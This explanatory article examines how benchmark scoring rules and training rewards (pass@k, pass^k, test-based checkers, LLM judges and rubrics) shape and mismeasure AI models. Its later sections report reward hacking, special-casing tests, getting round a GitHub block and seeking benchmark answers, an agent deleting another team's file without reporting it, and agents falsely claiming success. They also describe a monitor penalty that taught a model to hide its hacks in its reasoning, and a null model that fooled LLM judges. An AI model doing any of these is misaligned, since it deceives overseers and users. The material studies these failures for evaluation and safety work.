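That reply shows that a training programme that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but much of the gain may come from the teacher model. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k above the base model's level. Their experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training runs at frontier labs can achieve.

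### Training for the best of several attempts

A lab that wants a high pass@k can make it the training objective. Walder and Karkhanis of Google DeepMind do this by changing the rewards within each group of answers. If the model writes n answers, a right one gets a reward of k/n. A wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other answers include a right one. With 16 answers, 4 of them right, and k = 8, a right answer gets 0.50 and a wrong one 0.47. Training therefore does little to steer the model away from an unsuccessful approach when its other attempts already solve the problem.

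They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, for four different values of k and tested each version on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores are percentages:

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| pass@2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| pass@4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| pass@8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

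In each of the first four score columns, the version trained for that exact measure scored best. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@16 from 56.8% to 61.9% and lowered pass@1 from 51.2% to 48.6%. Some of the differences between neighbouring rows are within the margin of error. Still, these controlled comparisons are evidence that a model's strengths depend on the rule used to reward it during training. Walder and Karkhanis found that starting training with a large k and reducing it later improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

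In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) build a similar objective into a variant of GRPO. They divide a model's answers into sets of k and give every answer in a set the reward of its best member. To save computation, they reuse each answer in several sets. In their tests, this required a quarter as many answers as using separate sets, with no significant loss in pass@k. They then replace the random choice of sets with a formula that averages over all possible sets.

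Under that formula, the training signal disappears before the model gets every answer right. With 16 answers, 4 of them right, ordinary GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training for pass@4 reduces these to 0.61 and −0.20. With 12 right answers, the pass@4 advantages shrink to 0.02 and −0.07. Once 13 of the 16 are right, any four must include a right one, so every set earns the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that problem, even though it still fails nearly a fifth of the time.

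Chen, Qin and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed lab and Renmin University nevertheless found that their method raised pass@k without harming pass@1. They started from a model already trained for pass@1. Further training after the pass@k stage then raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score above those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles. On this account, pass@k training keeps a model trying varied approaches, and it can later learn to prefer the ones that work.

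Barakat and colleagues got a less favourable result with a small Qwen mathematics model. Over five runs of pass@8 training, its average pass@8 on 500 unseen problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They attribute the loss to interference between problems, in which the large weight on rarely solved problems magnifies changes that make the model worse at problems it usually solves. The gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 were slightly aligned at first, but during training they came to point in partly opposite directions.

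They also measured this interference in two larger models. In one of them, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones and reversed the overall direction of the update. The researchers had left out problems of middling difficulty, which probably makes the conflict look sharper than it would in a normal training set. Their theory is also consistent with Chen, Qin and colleagues' result, since pass@1 falls only if the updates from hard problems conflict with those from easy ones.

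Training for a particular measure isn't always the best way to raise it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that combines the signals from many values of k. This method beat Walder and Karkhanis's at pass@16, even when theirs was trained for pass@16, and beat ordinary reinforcement learning at pass@1.

No frontier lab appears to have reported using such an objective for a released model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ByteDance developed two of the methods, but demonstrated them on open models. NVIDIA's and Ai2's published recipes use GRPO with a separate reward for each attempt. Pass@k still influences the choice of tasks for commercial training, even where it doesn't set the reward. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees in effect wanted tasks with a pass@64 or pass@128 above zero.

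### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Grok 3 scored 93.3% by majority vote over 64 attempts. The chart compared this with a single-attempt score of about 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out their model's 64-vote score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

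A month later, Google's launch table for Gemini 2.5 Pro put single and multiple attempts in separate rows. It listed single-attempt scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 86.5% for o3-mini-high, and a multiple-attempt score of 93.3% for Grok 3. With one attempt each, Grok 3 was therefore 9 points behind, whereas xAI's chart had shown it about 7 points ahead. The vote was a legitimate measurement. It raised Grok 3's score by 16 points because the model's wrong answers tended to differ from one another, but a user would have to pay for 64 attempts to get the same benefit.

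Separate labels such as Google's prevent that confusion. But the label "multiple attempts" leaves out how many attempts the lab made and whether it chose the final answer by a vote, with another model or with a checker. Google DeepMind's latest benchmark report is more exact and names pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 separately.

### Right every time

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a customer service test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. One model acts as an agent for a shop or an airline while a second model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. A business handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so one success shows little about whether the agent is reliable.

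GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight (0.61⁸). It was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which pass@1 does not show.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind published on November 24, extended this approach to questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First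 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Under the strict rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. When one success was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% (all but one of the 136 families) and 100%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. A leaderboard that used only this lenient rule would have shown those models as nearly tied, although their scores under the strict rule differ widely.

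Astra failed roughly one in thirteen families, each of which requires 16 right answers. Rojas interprets this as a failure on roughly one easy question in thirteen, but on a single attempt Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly, so it was wrong about once in 45 tries. If those errors had fallen at random across all prompts, Astra would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed far more, so its mistakes cluster in a small number of families.

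The strict score combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different attempts, or it may answer one variant correctly every time and another wrongly every time. In either case it gets no credit for the family, but only the first kind comes from randomness in sampling. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols, which suggests that many of the failures are not careless mistakes.

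Humanity's First Exam also selects for easy questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd for a frontier model. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, but the raters' average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below Astra's 97.8%. The scores can be used to compare models under demanding conditions, but not to estimate their error rate on everyday requests.

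Kelly and colleagues blame the failures on benchmarks that reward a model's best performance, but they measured finished models and didn't test what caused the failures. There is no before-and-after comparison yet either, because the benchmark appeared in late November, too late to have influenced any released model.

GRPO's method offers one possible explanation. If a model answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 answers contain no error. Such groups provide no training signal, so the model learns from that question only in the remaining 15%, where ordinary training penalises the rare mistake heavily. A lab that selects training tasks for their difficulty may remove the question altogether.

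Using pass^k as the reward wouldn't solve this, because there would still be nothing to compare in a group where every attempt was right. A lab could instead find the variants its model sometimes gets wrong and train on those with an ordinary reward. DeepMind has published only 112 of the 544 prompts, so the lab would have to write most of the variants itself. Models would also need very high accuracy before the strict score stopped distinguishing them. If errors were spread evenly, a model right 99% of the time would pass 85% of the families, and one right 99.9% of the time would pass 98%.

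## Programs that check the output, as test and as reward

A leaderboard needs a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For mathematics, code and instructions about format, this is often a checker, a program that compares the output with conditions fixed in advance. A checker takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so a lab can use one on millions of training attempts as easily as on a few hundred test questions. However, it rewards output only for meeting the conditions its author managed to express in code.

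### Instructions a program can verify

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark for instruction-following, has 541 prompts. Each is a request for a piece of text with one to three constraints that a program can verify, such as a word count or a required keyword. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, calls IFEval the first to make this ability measurable, and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) counts 25 types of constraint in it. The program checks only the constraints. If the request is for a cover letter of at least 300 words that mentions logistics, 300 words of nonsense that include "logistics" will pass, and an excellent letter of 290 words will fail.

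Turning these checks into rewards takes almost no extra work. A lab can add any of the 25 instruction types to any request, so it can produce as many training prompts as it likes without copying one from IFEval. Tülu 3's final training stage, in 2024, rewarded the model for following checkable instructions, and Ai2 took some of Olmo 3's constraints from IFEval. Removing IFEval's prompts from the training data, the usual guard against contamination, therefore has little effect.

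Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how well models follow constraints they weren't trained on. It has 294 prompts and 58 new constraints, each with its own checking function. Some constraints require the model to count, copy or rearrange words and characters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the researchers conclude that "most models overfit on a small set of constraints" and that generalising to new ones is difficult.

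A lower score on IFBench than on IFEval would not prove this by itself, because the new constraints may be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning on checkable constraints and found that IFBench remained challenging even after training aimed at it, which fits both explanations. Separating them would require testing a model that had never trained on IFEval's constraint types, to measure how much harder the new constraints are for a model with no practice on the old ones.

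According to *LIFT*, IFBench came with a training set, IFTrain, that reuses the checkers as rewards. IFTrain leaves out the 58 test constraints, but a lab that uses it still trains on the benchmark's format, an ordinary request followed by short mechanical demands. Artificial Analysis used to count IFBench towards its Intelligence Index but now reports the score separately, so improving on IFBench no longer raises a model's score in the index.

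*LIFT* repeats this cycle. It objects that earlier constraints mostly concern format and apply to the whole response, and adds constraints on content and on particular parts of a response. It also publishes a training set and the software for generating more. Each new benchmark of this kind covers more of what people ask for, but Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints are hard to check, and that limiting themselves to checkable ones made some of theirs unnatural.

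### Gains from random rewards

In mathematics, the usual checker compares a model's final answer with a key. A 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, known as Spurious Rewards, cast doubt on the natural assumption that when a model's score rises after training with this checker, the model has learned from being rewarded for right answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards therefore produced almost three-quarters of that gain without any information about which answers were right.

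With random rewards, a right answer is no more likely than a wrong one to have a positive advantage, so the model should not improve. The review describes three competing explanations:

- Training methods such as GRPO limit, or "clip", how far one update can change the model. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, whereas Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
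- The model's strength may matter more than either. A later study found the bias from clipping too small to carry a signal, and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination from MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500, which gives the contamination explanation some support. But contamination can't easily explain the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). In one experiment, researchers used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem it could have memorised. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then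 reinforce.

The cause is still unknown, but the result limits what we can conclude from a rise in a maths score. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and in the original experiments Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The problem is therefore greatest when the test is older than the model. A lab could check for it by repeating the training with random rewards and subtracting the gain this produces. Wei and colleagues' comparison of two rewards for abstention is less exposed to the problem, because both versions of each model started from the same weights and would share any gain that didn't depend on the reward.

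### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Checkers for code can be more flexible, because tests can accept many solutions to a problem. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passed before the fix and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

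A lab can use the same result as a reward, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own training tasks, but the reward is only as good as the tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained unfair problems. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each, and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

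OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
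| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 82 have such flaws. If those 82 can't be solved from their descriptions, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI first found evidence of contamination in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed knowledge of it from the project's later release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or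 problem descriptions.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, it rejects a sensible patch from a model working only from the description but accepts one from a model that has memorized the original fix, so the benchmark measures memory on such problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after another audit. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

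In some of these tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little and could accept an incomplete fix. The agents found about 30 such tasks, and the engineers about 69. Leaving those aside, a model that solved every remaining task with fair tests would score roughly 75% to 77%. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some tasks whose tests or descriptions were unfair. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, although OpenAI had earlier found much less contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

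### What flawed tests teach

A lab that builds training tasks from old code changes, as these benchmarks do, is likely to end up with similar faults in its rewards. Suppose the tests accept a correct patch with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b, and the model writes a correct patch with probability p. The average reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

Suppose the tests pass a correct patch with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b. If a is greater than b, the model's average reward still rises when it writes correct patches more often, so random errors in the tests weaken the training signal without reversing it. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the signal is 60% as strong as with perfect tests.

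Errors in tests are seldom random. A test suite that checks only three inputs accepts every patch that handles those three, and the model can learn to write such patches. According to *Checking the Checkers*, how a model responds to training depends on the structure of the errors, the model's existing tendencies, and training conditions such as the budget and how much reward the model can earn honestly. A model must also be capable enough to come across the fault before it can exploit it. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even when researchers primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

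Special-casing is a simple form of reward hacking in which a model writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. To do this, the model needs to know something about the tests. It can read or run them in many coding tasks, though not in those in SWE-bench. Developers now look for such behaviour before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes reward hacking among the specific risks evaluated.

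GRPO encourages cheating whenever a shortcut passes more often than honest work does. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly 4 times, fails honestly 10 times and cheats successfully twice. The average reward is 0.375, so each pass has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure has −0.375. The advantages add up to +1.25 for the two cheating attempts and −1.25 for the 14 honest ones. Training makes honest solutions more likely too, but its overall push is away from honest attempts and towards cheating. This push is strongest on hard tasks, because honest work passes less often on them.

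If a task's tests are impossible to pass honestly, a model can earn the reward only by cheating. A lab might not notice such a task. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to meet a standard of one success in 64 or 128 tries, and a single pass by cheating would meet it.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by altering coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any pass is a sign of cheating. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often. One would expect this pattern if finding a shortcut takes skill. However, the benchmark tests models only after training, so it can't show how they learned to cheat.

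Training experiments provide better evidence on the cause. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding environments that the company had used for its products. According to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the model learned to hack its rewards and then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious actors. The researchers had also trained it on synthetic documents about reward hacking, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover such hacks by itself.

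Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on programming-contest problems, using open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack the reward. Anthropic's most important result for scoring rules, that a reward for passing tests can teach a model to cheat on them, has therefore held up outside the company. The wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs, which makes the broader claim about character less secure.

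### How often released models cheat

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects cases from real evaluations and training runs. When the developers of Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by seeking the grading material. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes identified the search benchmark BrowseComp while taking it and looked for the benchmark's answers online.

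These cases involve different tasks and can't be used to rank models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that can. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
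| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The first four figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the last from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal says the benchmark counts several kinds of misconduct, including tampering with the grader and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

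OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates. Since GPT-6.2 Astra also led Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, Humanity's First Exam, the link between strength and cheating in *ImpossibleBench* doesn't hold for every model. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than their strength, although the results don't show which part of the training made the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic may have fixed their graders, penalised cheating directly or trained their models to follow instructions more closely. The tracker can't explain the low rates, because Gray Swan launched it after these models came out.

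Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers detect it. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The institute uses a language model to search records of the model's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, but no real user would set such tasks.

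### Penalising a shortcut that the model mentions

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best if the model writes about its shortcuts. A lab might also use the monitor in training and deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. If passing the tests earns 1 point and the deduction is c, a shortcut earns 1 − c when the model mentions it and 1 when it doesn't. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. On a task it can't solve honestly, it can earn the full point only by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it.

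Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this kind of penalty reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

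If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). Those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, but someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often throughout training. This makes the result much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because it rules out that models just write less about hacking as training goes on. Still, the result rests on two small runs, and the size of the effect may differ for a frontier model. It does show that the penalty was itself a scoring rule, which rewarded the model for not mentioning hacks.

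### No credit for breaking a guardrail

A safer approach is to check more of what the model does. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Zapier, tests whether agents can carry out office work across 47 simulated applications such as email, calendars and customer databases. Its grader examines only the final state of those applications, not how the agent reached it. For example, it checks that the right email is in the "sent" folder and that the agent has updated the right customer's record.

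If the grader checked only for the right email, an agent could pass by emailing everyone in the company. Shepard and Salimans therefore added negative assertions, conditions that the agent must not violate. The original benchmark gives credit for a task only if the agent meets every condition. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks.

Shepard and Salimans looked for weaknesses in their own grader by training a model with reinforcement learning, using the benchmark's score as the reward. They then closed the shortcuts it found. Prime Intellect, whose software they used, describes a run in which the agent almost stopped retrieving data from the applications, although the tasks required it, and its reward didn't fall. The grader was evidently still giving credit for work the agent hadn't done. Other benchmark designers could use the same method, since a training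 run can search for faults more persistently than a human reviewer can. Zapier has also released 600 tasks that labs can train on, but keeps the tasks behind its leaderboard private.

Artificial Analysis runs a version with a different rule. It divides the conditions into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets 0 for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

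This rule makes caution worthwhile only when the agent has something to lose. Suppose an agent has achieved m of n objectives and is considering one more action, which will break a guardrail with probability g and otherwise achieve another objective. Its score is now m/n, and acting would make it (1 − g)(m + 1)/n on average. It should therefore act if

g < 1/(m + 1)

An agent should accept any risk below 25% if it has achieved three objectives, and any risk below 50% if it has achieved one. If it has achieved none, it should take the action whatever the risk, as long as there is some chance of success. Zapier's all-or-nothing rule favors risk-taking even more, because an agent loses nothing by taking risks until it has met every condition.

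The lowest possible score is 0, which an agent also gets for doing nothing. A company would much rather have an unfinished task than a message sent to the wrong customer, but this rule scores them the same. If the rule were used as a reward in GRPO, it would discourage both equally. The remedy is to give the harmful result a negative score, as AA-Omniscience's net score does for wrong answers.

Grading the final state also leaves out what the agent tells the user. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. An honest report of failure would have earned the same score of 0, so a model trained on this grader would have no incentive to give one.

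### Code that a maintainer would accept

A software patch can pass every test and still be unusable. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean acceptable patches for about 30% of the problems.

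The agents had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human developer normally would, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. But because METR examined patches that had passed, it could find tests that accept inadequate work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was least likely to find that fault, because it examined problems that a model often failed, and those mostly reveal tests that are too strict.

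FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition launched in June 2026, scores what METR's maintainers were asked to judge. To build it, Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided what they would require of a change. Some of their criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainers would not accept a patch that failed one, and any such patch scores 0. A patch that passes every blocker gets a weighted score that also reflects lesser matters such as style and readability.

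Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One takes the tests the agent wrote for its patch and runs them on the original, faulty code. If they pass there, they can't detect the fault, and the agent fails the check. Another limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A third has a language model adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because the tests expect different names, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

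At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both the full set of 150 tasks (51.8%) and the hardest 50 (13.4%). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, meaning their grader accepts far fewer bad patches. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, did the measuring, so an independent check would be useful. Artificial Analysis has since adopted version 2.0 of the benchmark for its index and kept the rule that a patch failing any blocker scores 0.

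One published task shows how fine the judgement can be. It asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. A user would see the same output either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination.

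A critic could say this is the same fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where the grader requires specific implementation details. But a maintainer chose this requirement deliberately and would enforce it in practice, whereas SWE-bench's tests often require a particular name only because the original programmer used it. That defence depends on the maintainers' judgement, and another maintainer might have accepted the patch.

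If a lab used FrontierCode's score as a reward, a model would gain less by special-casing the tests, because its patch would also have to satisfy the other blockers. The reward would also encourage small changes and meaningful tests, neither of which SWE-bench rewards. But nonzero rewards would be rare at first. If a model never clears every blocker on a task, all its attempts score 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to train on.

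Some of the benchmark's grading is also less certain than a program's check. No program can decide whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, so Lu and colleagues have a language model compare the patch with a written criterion. Shepard and Salimans avoided this in AutomationBench because they didn't want one model's score to depend on another model's judgement. To look for weaknesses in the grading, Lu and colleagues require each task's author to try to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. They also have Devin, Cognition's coding agent, try to cheat the grader.

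## Language-model judges and rubrics

Benchmarks usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, when an ordinary program can't do the grading, such as deciding whether a legal memo is sound or a medical answer is clear. In version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, tests that use a language model for at least part of the grading carry 60% of the weight. For AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which supply 25 of those 60 points, the grader only compares a short answer with a known one. In the rest, the grader assesses a piece of work, such as a code change in FrontierCode or a set of business documents.

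In pairwise judging, the judge compares two outputs and chooses the better one. In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, two models might each prepare a budget from the same client files. Software labels the budgets A and B at random, and the judge reads the task, the source files and both budgets before choosing. A Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into ratings. Nobody has to define a good budget in advance, so a model gains from anything that makes the judge prefer its work.

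In rubric judging, someone writes a list of criteria with points attached, and the judge decides whether the output meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric awards 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and 8 in total for three lesser criteria. A reply that meets only the first two criteria earns 10 of 22 points, or 45%. Adding the explanation raises the score to 64%.

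### Long answers and a reply that never changed

AlpacaEval, an early pairwise benchmark, had a judge compare a model's replies with a baseline model's replies to the same instructions, and reported how often the model won. Judges tended to favour longer replies, so a model could win more often by writing more.

Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for reply length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two replies. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both replies were equally long. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

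The correction did not entirely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one version of Llama 3 8B scored from 23% to 29% on the corrected measure, depending on the reply length the researchers asked for.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues found a much larger weakness by testing a "null model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, which also use LLM judges. These scores came from fooling the judge. The attack was deliberate, and it isn't evidence that any lab did the same. But reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that score well, so it could find ways to fool a judge without anyone intending it.

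Newer tests give the judge more guidance. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, combines pass-or-fail criteria with pairwise comparisons of analysis and presentation. The judge prompt for Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, includes an instruction to ignore any text in the submitted work that addresses the judge or asks it to change a verdict.

### From HealthBench to a training reward

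OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply. The conversations came from models and from people trying to provoke errors (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026).

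*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and negative points apply when a reply does something harmful or unhelpful. The judge considers each criterion separately, and the score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

A single conversation can score below zero. The benchmark averages all the conversations and limits the result to the range from 0 to 100%.

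Two months later, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this kind of rubric as a reward. They had OpenAI models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave each answer one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points.

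This model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. It also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The GPQA gain is hard to attribute to a lenient judge, because software checks the chosen option against an answer key.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

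| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating, with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
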